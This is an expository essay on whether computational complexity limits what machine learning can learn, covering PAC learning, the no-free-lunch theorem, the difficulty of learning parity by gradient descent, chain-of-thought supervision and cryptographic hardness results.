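# Whether computational complexity limits what machine learning systems can learn

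## What it means for a problem to be hard to compute or hard to learn

Computational complexity theory is the study of how much time and memory problems require, and how fast those requirements grow as the problems get larger. Machine learning is a way of building programs from examples instead of explicit instructions. Both fields bear on the old question of whether some things are too complex for a machine to learn from examples, however much data and hardware it has.

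Sceptics have given several reasons to think that computational complexity limits what machine learning systems can learn. Some argue that learning itself is intractable, because so many rules could fit the examples that no feasible search would find the right one. Others argue that a language model does only a small, fixed amount of computation for each word it produces, so it must fail on problems that need more. A third argument is that if every step in a long chain has some chance of error, the final answer will almost certainly be wrong. The broadest argument is about complex systems, such as the atmosphere or the brain, which have many interacting parts and overall behaviour that is hard to derive from those parts. It claims that no computer model will capture these systems because they are nonlinear.

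However, Fortnow's *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (2026) lists translation, computer vision, chess and Go, protein folding and programming among the complex behaviour that machine learning has modelled.

"Complexity" means different things in different arguments. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, warns against confusing computational complexity with the "complexity theory" that studies complex systems, which have many interacting parts. Factoring a large number into primes seems to be very hard to compute even though it involves no interacting parts, while a one-line law gives the pressure of a box of gas, which has an astronomical number of them.

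### Three meanings of "linear"

"Linear" is just as ambiguous. In mathematics, a linear function has an output proportional to its input, so doubling the input doubles the output. In ordinary speech, linear reasoning goes one step after another. People also use the word loosely for anything simple or predictable. The complaint that machines think linearly while the world is nonlinear mixes these meanings. A pocket calculator works strictly one step at a time, but it can square numbers, and squaring is nonlinear in the mathematical sense because a number's square is not proportional to the number.

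The mathematical meaning does matter for neural networks, because they contain linear parts. A neural network is a function made of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The core of a layer multiplies its input x by a table of adjustable numbers W, the weights, and adds a list of constants b (strictly, this makes the layer linear up to a constant shift). Suppose a network has two such layers and nothing else. Its output is

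W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂),

which is again one table times x plus one list of constants. A hundred layers collapse into one in the same way, so stacking them gains nothing. Such a network cannot even compute "exclusive or", the function of two bits that equals 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1. For any function of this form, the outputs at (0,0) and (1,1) add up to the same total as the outputs at (0,1) and (1,0). Exclusive or would need 0 + 0 to equal 1 + 1.

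Practical networks therefore apply a nonlinear function between layers. A common choice, max(0, z), replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. That is enough to repair the failure, since

max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2 max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

gives exactly the right value for all four inputs. Universal approximation theorems extend the point: with enough units of this kind, a network can come as close as anyone likes to any continuous function on a bounded range. So the objection from nonlinearity fails if it means that networks can compute only proportional functions. The theorems concern expressivity, which is what a network can compute under some setting of its weights. They give no assurance that anyone can find the setting.

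### Training and running a language model

Gradient descent searches for the weights, starting from random values. At each step, it measures the network's error on a batch of examples, calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower that error, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. Many steps usually reduce the error a lot, but no general theorem guarantees that they lead to the best weights, or even to good ones.

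A language model is a network that predicts text. It handles text in tokens, short chunks that average three to four bytes by Fortnow's estimate, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Most current language models are transformers. In each layer of a transformer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier tokens, weighted by content, into the numbers that represent the current token. A small network then processes each position separately. The number of layers is fixed, at about a hundred in leading models according to Fortnow, so the model performs the same number of successive operations for each token however hard the question is.

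Chain of thought loosens that restriction because the model outputs intermediate steps as tokens, which become part of its input before it answers. Fortnow compares this to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which writes symbols on a tape and reads them back. A very shallow circuit can compute such a machine's next state from its current one. A network with suitable weights could therefore carry out any computation that finishes in a reasonable number of steps by writing out each state in turn, though the argument shows only that such weights exist. Working step by step adds power here, roughly the opposite of what the complaint about linear thinking would suggest.

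### Growth, P and NP

Complexity theorists judge whether a method takes a reasonable number of steps by how that number grows with the size of the input, n, which might be the number of digits or the number of towns on a map. A method that takes n^2 or n^3 steps is polynomial, and a method that takes 2^n steps is exponential. On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, an n^3 method finishes an input of size 100 in a thousandth of a second. A 2^n method needs about 13 days at n = 50 and about 4 × 10^13 years at n = 100. A computer a thousand times faster would let the 2^n method handle inputs only about ten units larger in the same time, because 2^10 is about a thousand.

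A problem is intractable if it is solvable in principle, but only with resources that grow faster than any polynomial in n. This boundary is a convention, and it does not always match what is practical. In his survey *P ?= NP*, Aaronson (2017) grants that a method taking 1.0000001^n steps would be faster than one taking n^1000 at any practical input size. He defends the convention by observing that most of the polynomial-time problems that people care about turn out to have linear, quadratic or cubic methods.

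P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. Checking a proposed assignment is quick, but a formula with 100 variables has 2^100 possible assignments. Every problem in P is also in NP. Nearly all complexity theorists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

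A reduction from problem A to problem B is an efficient procedure that solves A using a solver for B, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. Cook and Levin proved that satisfiability is NP-hard even when the formula is a list of clauses with at most three variables each, a version called 3SAT. Researchers have since proved that hundreds of practical problems are NP-hard, including the travelling salesperson problem. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP.

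This kind of hardness is a limit on computation itself. Aaronson observes in the survey that if P and NP differ, the limit plausibly applies to human brains as much as to electronic computers. An NP-hardness proof alone therefore cannot show that people can do something machines cannot. In his example of a robot uprising, the robots would need only imperfect heuristics that were better than ours, not the ability to solve arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time.

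### Worst case and average case

NP-hardness also concerns the worst case, meaning the hardest input of a given size. The average difficulty over inputs drawn from a stated distribution can be very different. In random 3SAT, the clauses are chosen at random. Almost every formula has a solution when there are few clauses per variable, and almost none does when there are many. The difficulty seems to peak in between, near 4.27 clauses per variable. Aaronson reports that an algorithm called survey propagation solves random formulas quickly even very close to that peak.

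Some problems are hard in practice as well as in the worst case. The same algorithm fails badly on random formulas with four variables per clause. Cryptography depends on problems that are hard on average, since a cipher is useless if only a few of its messages are hard to decode. It is an open question whether P ≠ NP implies that NP contains any problem of that kind. Aaronson also suspects that heuristics look good in everyday experience partly because people don't attempt searches they know to be hopeless. A trained system may therefore do well or badly on typical instances of a task that has been proved NP-hard, and doing well doesn't contradict the proof.

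### Learning from examples

In the problems discussed so far, the rule is given and only the answer is missing, but a learner has to find the rule as well. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) defined this task mathematically. The learner receives examples of an unknown concept, drawn from a probability distribution that it need not know. (In the original version, the learner could also put questions to an oracle.) A class of concepts is learnable if a single algorithm can, for every concept in the class and every distribution, produce with high probability a rule that errs on only a small fraction of future examples, and do so in polynomial time. This is usually called "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning.

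Aaronson's essay sets out how many examples suffice. Let H be a finite set of candidate rules that contains the true one, let ε be the error rate that the learner tolerates, and let δ be the acceptable chance of failure. Then

m = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ)

examples are enough for any rule in H that fits all of them to be good. The proof is short. A bad rule, one that errs more often than ε, fits a single random example with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all m with probability below (1 − ε)^m. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is below |H|(1 − ε)^m, and the formula keeps this at or below δ.

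The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the size of H, so surprisingly few are needed. With 2^100 candidate rules, an error rate of 1% and a failure chance of 1%, about 7,400 are enough. But the theorem doesn't provide a way to find a rule that fits them. Testing the candidates one at a time, at a billion a second, would take the same 4 × 10^13 years as before.

Valiant proved that three kinds of logical expression are learnable in his sense. He expected that the class of all efficiently computable functions is not, because a learner for that whole class could break any cipher. Kearns and Valiant later showed that even inferring the grammar of certain simple formal languages from labelled sentences is as hard as breaking widely used ciphers. Aaronson concludes that if those ciphers are secure, learning is sometimes impossible "purely because of computational complexity",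 even with plenty of data. Valiant argued that if the learnable classes are so narrow, a teacher has to break a complicated concept into simpler ones and teach those in order.

Two features of the definition limit what such negative results can prove about a given system. First, the algorithm must be able to learn every concept in the class, so a class can be unlearnable even if many of its concepts are easy to learn. Second, the guarantee covers only future examples from the same distribution as the training examples. Aaronson considers this the model's most serious drawback, because it describes a student who studies for an exam using last year's questions but not a scientist like Einstein who predicts a new kind of phenomenon.

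### No free lunch and inductive bias

The formula also assumes that H leaves out most conceivable rules. Without that assumption, learning fails. Wolpert and Schaffer proved in the 1990s that every learner's accuracy on unseen examples averages exactly 50% over all possible yes-or-no labellings (restated by Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023, in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*).

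Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, use a count to show that data alone don't determine a function's value at an unseen input. Their example uses functions that send each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in that range, with the data f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. About 288 quintillion functions (19^16) fit these data, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible value of f(0). Most people would guess f(x) = x, which gives f(0) = 0, but the remainder of x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) after division by 19 fits the data equally well and gives f(0) = 9.

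A learner favours one of these functions over the other because of its inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others that fit the same data. It cannot acquire this bias from experience unless it starts with some preferences. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same count to a learner that picks its bias from earlier problems and to a toy model of evolution. In both cases, starting with no preferences leads to results no better than chance.

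The theorem would put a ceiling on neural networks, as people sometimes suggest it does, only if real problems looked like random labellings, and the evidence is that they don't. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets far below the size that random labels would need. They also found that GPT-3, and even untrained language models with random weights, gave higher probability to sequences that a short expression can generate. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) goes as far as to claim that no real learning problem fits the theorem's setting. It also cautions, I think more importantly, that smoothness and similar regularities connect nearby inputs, so they help a network fill gaps within its data but help much less outside the range of that data.

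Researchers disagree about how much a general bias towards simplicity can explain. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that a bias towards programs that are short, relative to the information already at hand, is the only known answer to the theorem, and that frontier AI systems roughly approximate it. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), named after the idealised learner behind that view, counters that every learning method, including deep networks, has restrictive biases, and that identifying one is only the start of an explanation. Either way, what a learner can achieve on a particular task depends on whether its bias suits that task, which the theorem alone does not determine.

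### Four limits on a trained system

A trained system can fail to give the right answer for four different reasons:

- Representation: no setting of the weights computes the function. This is a failure of expressivity.
- Training: good weights exist, but the training procedure cannot find them from a feasible number of examples and steps. This is a failure of learnability.
- Computation per answer: the function needs more successive operations than the network performs before it answers. A longer chain of thought may help.
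- Information in the data: the data do not determine the answer, so that even an unlimited computer could only guess.

The limits also have different remedies. A different architecture may fix a failure of representation, but missing data require new measurements. The limits can overlap, since a network of fixed depth cannot represent in a single pass a function that needs too many successive operations. Still, a proof about one limit rarely applies to another. The 7,400 examples above contain all the information the learner needs, but the search may still be infeasible.

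### A taxonomy of sceptical arguments

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts arguments against language models by the kind of limit each is based on. Guerzhoy's standard is human-level language generation, which he admits is hard to define. The examples in the table follow his readings of the critics, several of whom might object.

| Kind of argument | Claim about human-level language | Example |
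|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable | No Turing machine can generate it | Penrose's argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorems |
| Intractable | A machine could generate it, but only with infeasible resources | Fodor's appeal to the "frame problem", that of working out what an action leaves unchanged |
| Unlearnable | A feasible program exists, but language models cannot learn it from feasible amounts of data | LeCun's argument that language models lack a model of the world |
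| Unrepresentable | Language models lack the capacity to compute it | The "stochastic parrots" comparison with models that only count short word sequences |
| Category error | Generating it is not a computational process at all | Bender and Koller's claim that training on form alone cannot lead to meaning |

Guerzhoy finds that many of the arguments are claims about learnability, even when their wording suggests something stronger. LeCun's argument is typical. Universal approximation theorems suggest that a large enough network could represent a model of the world, so the open question is whether a network can learn one from text alone. But the finding depends partly on how Guerzhoy classifies the arguments. When a critic denies that language models encode some mechanism, Guerzhoy treats the denial as a claim about learnability by default. A reader who took such denials as claims about architecture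 would count fewer arguments about learnability.

Experiments can refute claims about learnability. In 2020 Bender and Koller judged that GPT-2 could not complete "Three plus five equals" and argued that no pure language model could. Guerzhoy points to GPT-3's success as a possible refutation. His category "unlearnable from feasible amounts of data" merges two of the four limits, because it covers both searches that fail and data that contain too little information. He places in that category a claimed proof by van Rooij and colleagues that human-like AI cannot be learned.

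Guerzhoy also challenges the sceptics by pointing out that physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. He argues that anyone who thinks producing such creatures is intractable must accept either that P equals NP or that something exponentially unlikely happened here. This argument is loose, because intractability describes how the required computation grows as inputs get larger, and evolution dealt with a single case of a single size. His more general conclusion is easier to accept. He finds that even the arguments that can be stated precisely are far from proof, usually because cognitive science cannot yet specify the task or because worst-case results don't settle the average case.

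## Parity: a simple rule that gradient descent struggles to find

An early and influential argument about what neural networks cannot do concerned exclusive or (XOR), which a purely linear network cannot compute. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed the perceptron, which in its simplest form has no layer between input and output. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. This threshold makes the perceptron nonlinear, but it still cannot compute XOR. To do so, its totals at (0,0) and (1,1) would both have to be zero or less, and its totals at (0,1) and (1,0) would both have to be above zero. That is impossible because the two pairs of totals have the same sum. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) describes the book, which paid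 a lot of attention to functions like XOR, as one of the main causes of scepticism about neural networks in the 1970s.

One hidden layer removes the obstacle, and the formula that gives XOR for two bits extends to more. If s is the number of ones in the input, it becomes:

max(0, s) − 2 max(0, s − 1) + 2 max(0, s − 2) − 2 max(0, s − 3) + …

This zigzags between 0 and 1 as s grows, and equals 1 exactly when s is odd. A hidden layer with k units can therefore compute whether the number of ones among k bits is odd.

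That function is called parity, and it becomes a learning problem when the learner doesn't know which bits count. Suppose someone secretly chooses k of the n positions in a string of bits. The label of a string is 1 if the number of ones in the chosen positions is odd, and 0 if it is even. With n = 5 and positions 1, 3 and 4 chosen, the string 10110 has three ones in those positions, so its label is 1, while 11010 has two, so its label is 0. The learner receives random strings with their labels and has to predict the labels of new strings.

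For n = 50, there are 19,600 ways to choose 3 positions and about 1.3 × 10^14 ways to choose 25. A small network can represent the rule for any of these choices and apply it in one pass. The data also determine which choice is correct, so parity is a good test of the training limit on its own.

### Recovering the rule by algebra

Let cᵢ be 1 if position i is among the chosen ones and 0 if it isn't. Each example then gives a linear equation in the unknown c's, with arithmetic modulo 2 (so 1 + 1 = 0):

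c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ = y.

Take n = 3 and the examples 110 with label 1, 011 with label 1, and 111 with label 0. They give c₁ + c₂ = 1, c₂ + c₃ = 1 and c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 0. Subtracting the first equation from the third leaves c₃ = 1, so c₂ = 0 and c₁ = 1. The secret positions are 1 and 3.

This is Gaussian elimination, the method schools teach for solving simultaneous equations. It needs n independent equations, which slightly more than n random examples will usually provide, and takes about n³ steps. For n = 50, that means about fifty examples and on the order of a hundred thousand steps, even if the number of chosen positions is unknown, so that all 2^50 subsets are possible.

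The method depends on the labels being right, though. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman explain in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* that elimination works by adding examples together, which compounds any errors. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, the sum of s labels is correct with probability 1/2 + (1/2)^(s+1). For 25 labels, the advantage over a coin toss is about 1.5 × 10^−8. Their algorithm for noisy parity takes 2^O(n/log n) steps, only slightly better than exponential. Noiseless parity is hard only for some efficient learners, but most researchers believe that no efficient algorithm exists for noisy parity, and cryptographers have built ciphers on variants of it.

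### Why averages carry almost no signal

*Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) defines a learner that receives statistics about labelled examples instead of the examples themselves. For each query, the learner specifies a property, such as "the first two bits are equal and the label is 1", and a tolerance τ. It then receives the probability that a random example has that property, accurate to within τ. An efficient statistical query learner can make only polynomially many queries, and each tolerance must be at least one over a polynomial.

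This restriction looks mild. Kearns showed that such learners can cope with randomly wrong labels and can learn practically every class then known to be learnable in Valiant's sense, with the notable exception of parity.

The reason is that any two different parities are uncorrelated. Their sets of positions must differ in at least one position, and flipping the bit there changes one parity but not the other. If we pair each of the 2^n strings with its flipped version, the parities agree on one string in each pair and disagree on the other, so they agree on exactly half of all strings. A guess with 24 of the 25 positions right therefore predicts the labels no better than a guess with none right, and a learner that scores its guesses by accuracy can't tell which wrong guesses are close.

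Cleverer questions don't help much. If we write the labels as +1 and −1 and define the correlation of two functions as the average of their product, the parities behave like perpendicular directions in a space with 2^n dimensions. For any function with values between −1 and 1, Pythagoras' theorem then implies that the squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1. So fewer than 1/τ² parities can correlate with it more strongly than the tolerance τ, which is under a million parities if τ is 0.001. The answer "no correlation, to within the tolerance" is accurate for all the other candidates, so it eliminates fewer than a million of the 1.3 × 10^14.

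Kearns proved the result by showing that the true answer to any fixed query barely depends on the secret. The variance of that answer across all parities on n bits is at most 1/2^(n+2). For n = 50, the standard deviation is at most about 1.5 × 10^−8, and a learner would need something like 10^15 examples to estimate an average that precisely. The proof doesn't rely on an unproven assumption such as P ≠ NP, because the answers lack the information needed to identify the secret, however much computing time the learner has.

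Avrim Blum and five co-authors, including Kearns, turned the argument into a general count in 1994. Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, gives their theorem in this form: if a class contains d functions that are nearly uncorrelated with each other, then a learner with tolerance τ needs at least

(dτ² − 1)/2

queries to do even slightly better than guessing. With τ = 0.001, the bound is about 63 million queries for n = 50 and k = 25, and about 5 × 10^22 for n = 100 and k = 50. For n = 50 and k = 3 it comes out negative, so at that tolerance it rules out nothing. The number of chosen positions matters much more than the length of the string.

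### From averages to gradients

Gradient descent computes averages too. On a large batch, the gradient is close to the average, over all possible examples, of some function of the input and the label. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah calculated how much such a gradient depends on the secret parity.

The calculation is short for squared error. Let p(x) be the network's output and h(x) the correct label. The gradient for a weight w is the average of

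(p(x) − h(x)) · ∂p/∂w,

where ∂p/∂w is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. The part with p(x) is the same for every parity. Only the average of h(x) · ∂p/∂w depends on the secret, and this is the correlation of the secret parity with a fixed function. The Pythagorean argument applies again. The variance of the whole gradient across the 2^n parities is at most G²/2^n, where G measures how sensitive the output is to the weights. At any given setting of the weights, nearly all parities produce nearly the same gradient, so following it leads to nearly the same place whichever parity is the right one. The theorem holds for every architecture, and a deeper or wider network would escape it only if its sensitivity grew exponentially.

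Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also tested this by choosing a random subset of n positions and training a network with one hidden layer of 10n units, more than enough to represent any parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as n increased, and at around n = 30 the network did no better than chance in a reasonable time. The difficulty comes from the random choice of the subset. If the rule is always the parity of all the bits, a designer can choose an architecture to suit it, and a recurrent network was already known to learn that rule.

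### What precise gradient descent can imitate

Gradient descent can learn parity on some networks. Abbe and Sandon proved that gradient descent on one example at a time can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples, if the network has a suitable design and initial weights. Some parts of their network carry out ordinary computation and are designed so that training doesn't change them. In other parts, the gradient step alters particular weights in a controlled way, so that those weights serve as memory. The network is effectively a computer that takes the training examples as input, so it can learn parity by running Gaussian elimination. Constructing the network takes polynomial time and doesn't depend on which parity is the secret one.

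They also proved a negative result for averaged gradients. If each step uses the gradient over the whole distribution plus a little random noise, no network of polynomial size learns random parities in fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, for large n and with limits on step size and gradient size. This holds even when the noise is exponentially small. Averaging cancels almost all the information about the secret that the gradient from a single example would retain.

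Between these extremes, the outcome depends on batch size and numerical precision. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) studies gradients whose entries are cut off at −1 and 1 and rounded to multiples of ρ. For batches smaller than 1/(8ρ), gradient descent can imitate any learner that works from examples. For batches much larger than log(n)/ρ², it is no more powerful than a statistical query learner. With ρ = 0.001, the first result covers batches of fewer than 125 examples, and the second covers batches well above a million times log n. Much ordinary training is covered by the first result or by neither.

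So the statistical query bound is not a general limit on gradient descent. But the positive theorem gives little practical hope, since nobody builds networks to run elimination inside their own weight updates. Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to use their construction, and present it as proof that negative results about deep learning need extra assumptions. They conjecture that ordinary networks, which start from random weights that favour no position over another, can't be trained to learn functions like large random parities even without added noise. That conjecture, the noisy-gradient theorem and the failed experiments give good reason to think, but don't prove, that standard training won't find large parities.

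These bounds also apply only to networks that learn the rule by changing their weights, not to a trained language model that reads fifty examples in its prompt and solves the equations in its chain of thought.

### Small parities, long plateaus and hidden progress

Gradient descent does much better when k is small. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on every combination of n = 10, 20 or 30 and k = 2, 3 or 4, with fresh random examples at each step. They used fifteen network configurations, from ordinary two-layer networks to single neurons with a sine-wave response, and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. Every combination succeeded within 100,000 steps, by the lenient criterion that at least a fifth of 25 random starts reach 100% accuracy for some learning rate. Transformers also learned the task, but needed batches of at least 16.

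This is consistent with the failure at n = 30 in 2017. A random subset of the 30 positions has about 15 members, and there are 155 million subsets of size 15, compared with 27,405 of size 4. Barak and colleagues found that the number of training steps grew roughly as n^O(k), close to the best that a statistical query learner can do. Training is therefore feasible for k = 3 but not for k = 25. Even for small k, the number of steps grew more steeply at larger n.

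With n = 50 and k = 3, the networks' error stayed near 50% for most of the run and then fell abruptly to zero. Barak and colleagues give good evidence that training was not a random search for the right three positions. A random search is more likely to succeed on its first attempt than on any particular later one, but none of their million runs succeeded unusually early. The time to success depended mainly on the initial weights and much less on which examples arrived. Widening the network also brought diminishing returns, whereas a random search would speed up in proportion to the number of parallel attempts.

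Their alternative explanation starts from a weak signal in the gradient. If bits are written as +1 and −1, the parity of a set of bits is their product. A single unit max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ) with every weight equal to 1 is active when most bits are +1. Up to a constant factor, the gradient for weight i is the correlation between a majority vote of the bits and the product of xᵢ and the label. If position i is one of the k chosen positions, multiplying by xᵢ cancels that bit and leaves a parity of k − 1 bits. Otherwise, it adds a bit and gives a parity of k + 1 bits. A majority vote correlates more strongly with the smaller parity. With 51 bits and k = 2, the correlations are about 0.11 for a chosen position and 0.002 for any other, ignoring signs.

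Each chosen position therefore gets a stronger push than the rest, and training amplifies the difference step by step. For larger k, the gap shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes about n^(k−1) examples. The network's predictions remain useless until the right weights are large enough to dominate, so the error doesn't reflect this progress during the plateau. Well before the error fell, Barak and colleagues could distinguish a network learning a parity from one training on random labels by measuring how far the weights had moved from their initial values.

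The proofs cover fewer cases than the experiments. For ordinary two-layer networks, they require special initial weights and batch sizes that grow as n^k, although small batches worked in practice. For a simplified network that multiplies k linear functions together, the proof covers any batch size. Another theorem shows that the plateau also appears when this network's training is idealised as infinitely small steps, with the error staying above 49% for nearly all of the training time. When the researchers reused a small fixed set of examples, they also saw "grokking", in which a network fits all of its training examples and only much later starts to predict new ones correctly.

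A network that has shown no improvement after a long training run may still be close to learning the task, so a flat error curve does not by itself prove that the task is unlearnable.

### Training on intermediate steps

A large parity becomes easy to learn if the training data include the intermediate steps. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) arranges these steps as a binary tree, multiplying pairs of the chosen bits first, then pairs of the results, until a single value remains. For k = 25, this takes 24 multiplications in five levels.

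Suppose each training example lists all 24 intermediate values and training penalises errors in each. The learner then faces 24 separate problems, each a parity of two earlier values. With n = 50, at most 73 values are available at any step, so the learner chooses among at most 2,628 pairs. Without the intermediate values, it faces a single search among 1.3 × 10^14 subsets, with no partial credit.

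*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) proves that a simple recurrent network trained with intermediate labels can learn parities of half the bits to any desired error in a polynomial number of gradient updates. Without those labels, its error stays close to 50% unless the number of updates is exponential. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, extended this work to a one-layer transformer. They showed that a single gradient update is enough with teacher forcing, where the model receives the correct earlier steps while it learns each new one. If the model has to generate the whole chain itself, it can still learn efficiently, but it needs additional data to check whether its intermediate steps are sound.

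The effect also appears with images. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network k small images, each containing a line that sloped up or down, and had it predict the parity of the slopes. They trained one version for 20,000 steps on only the final answer, and another for 2,500 steps with labels for the individual slopes as well. The version with the extra labels learned much faster. As k grew, the version without them stopped making any progress.

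The gain here comes from the labels, because whoever wrote the intermediate values knew which positions were the secret ones, and the labels contain that information in small pieces. Valiant had this arrangement in mind when he argued that a teacher must break a complicated concept into simpler ones. Written steps can also increase what a transformer is able to compute, but that doesn't explain this gain, since a small network could already represent the answer.

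### Whether reinforcement learning finds the steps

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own steps and earns a reward if the final answer is correct. If models could discover useful steps this way, nobody would need to supply them.

*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) examines a model that scans a string from left to right and decides whether to include each bit in the parity or ignore it. One sequence of decisions gives the right answer for every string. According to the paper, learning depends on an advantage condition, which roughly means that a correct decision at one step must raise the chance of a reward at the end. Parity gives no such advantage. If even one decision is wrong, the final answer is right exactly half of the time, and correcting one of several mistakes does not change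 that. With a 50-bit string, a model that starts by deciding at random has a 1 in 2^50 chance of making every decision correctly. The paper attributes this difficulty to parity itself rather than to its own framework, and the argument supports that, because the same lack of correlation defeats a statistical query learner. The condition also depends on the model's starting point, so earlier training that favours the right steps can help.

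*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) provides some of that help by first training a model to predict two kinds of sequences. Some contain only the input bits and their parity, and others also include every running product along the way. Reinforcement learning starts after the model has seen these worked solutions.

*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) introduces AdaBack, a method that gives the model the first part of a correct solution, rewards it for completing the rest, and reveals less as training goes on. The paper tests AdaBack on a chain in which each new value is a parity of three earlier ones, a task where ordinary supervised training fails when the training set is small. Early in training, the model has to find only the last few steps, so a random attempt has a realistic chance of earning a reward, and the model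 eventually learns the whole chain. Because AdaBack requires correct solutions to reveal, this result does not show that reinforcement learning can find the steps unaided.

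## Pseudorandom numbers: patterns that no efficient learner can predict

Gradient descent fails to learn large parities, but Gaussian elimination finds them easily when the labels are correct. Cryptographers need functions that are hard for every efficient method to learn. They can build such functions from a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random key into a much longer string of bits.

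Fortnow uses the standard definition, in which a generator is secure if no efficient test can distinguish its output from truly random bits. The test can be any polynomial-time program that answers yes or no, such as one that counts the 1s or tries to compress the string. For every such program, the chance of a "yes" must be almost the same on generated strings as on random strings. The difference must shrink faster than 1 over any polynomial in the string's length.

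Generated strings are nevertheless extremely rare. A generator with a 128-bit key can produce at most 2^128 different million-bit strings, out of 2^1,000,000 possible ones. A computer with unlimited time could recognise the generated strings by running the generator on every key, but at a billion keys a second this would take about 10^22 years.

A string that passes every efficient test for randomness cannot be predicted efficiently either. Suppose an efficient program could read the start of such a string and guess the next bit correctly 51% of the time. No program can beat 50% on truly random bits, so counting the correct guesses would be an efficient test that tells the string apart from a random one.

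This makes a generator useful as a cipher. The sender adds the generated bits to the message bits, modulo 2, and a receiver with the same key adds them again to cancel them out. An eavesdropper who knows how the message begins, perhaps because it starts with a standard header, can work out the first generated bits. If she could learn to predict the later bits from those, she could read the rest of the message.

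A few hundred bits of a pseudorandom generator's output usually determine its 128-bit key, and a small program that contains the key can compute every later bit. Someone training a network on that output can therefore have enough data and a large enough network, but she has no feasible way to find the program.

### The eavesdropper as a learner

*Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) used this connection to prove that some learning problems are hard. The argument concerns public-key ciphers, in which the receiver publishes the encoding function but keeps secret the information needed for decoding. An eavesdropper can encode any message x herself as f(x). Each pair of f(x) and x is a correctly labelled example of the decoding function, and she can make as many as she likes. If she could learn the decoding function from these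 examples, she could read other people's messages.

The RSA cipher works this way. In a toy version, the receiver publishes the numbers 33 and 3. To encode the message 4, the sender computes 4^3 = 64 and takes the remainder after division by 33, which is 31. The receiver knows that 33 = 3 × 11 and uses these factors to calculate a secret exponent, 7. Dividing 31^7 by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. Real versions use numbers with hundreds of digits, and nobody has published an efficient way for an ordinary computer to decode messages without the factors.

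The decoding function has a small circuit, so an algorithm that could learn every small circuit would break the cipher. Kearns and Valiant credit the result for general circuits to Goldreich and colleagues, who proved it in 1986 assuming only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

Kearns and Valiant extended the result to much simpler classes, including logical formulas and constant-depth threshold circuits, which they describe as a simplified kind of neural network. They made decoding simpler by including repeated squares of the encoded number in each example. In the toy version, squaring 31 repeatedly gives 4 and then 16, modulo 33. The decoder only has to compute 31 × 4 × 16, which again leaves a remainder of 4.

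The result applies to any learner that runs in polynomial time and produces a rule that can be evaluated in polynomial time. It also rules out learners that do only slightly better than guessing, because earlier work had shown that predicting a single bit of an RSA message slightly better than chance is as hard as decoding the whole message. Angluin and Kharitonov showed in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* that several of these classes remain hard even if the learner can choose inputs and ask for their labels.

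These results all depend on unproven assumptions. Kearns and Valiant assume that at least one of three problems is intractable: decoding RSA, factoring certain products of two primes, or recognising which numbers are squares modulo such a product. Each assumption is at least as strong as P ≠ NP. All three fail for a learner with a large quantum computer, because Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, factors numbers efficiently on such a machine. Goldreich and colleagues' result would still hold if some other one-way function were hard for quantum computers to invert.

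### Representing complexity as chance

Fortnow argues that machine learning can cope with complex behaviour, even if small circuits are hard to learn, because trained models produce probabilities and so can treat whatever they cannot compute as random. He compares this to Laplace's view that people use probability to make up for their ignorance of causes.

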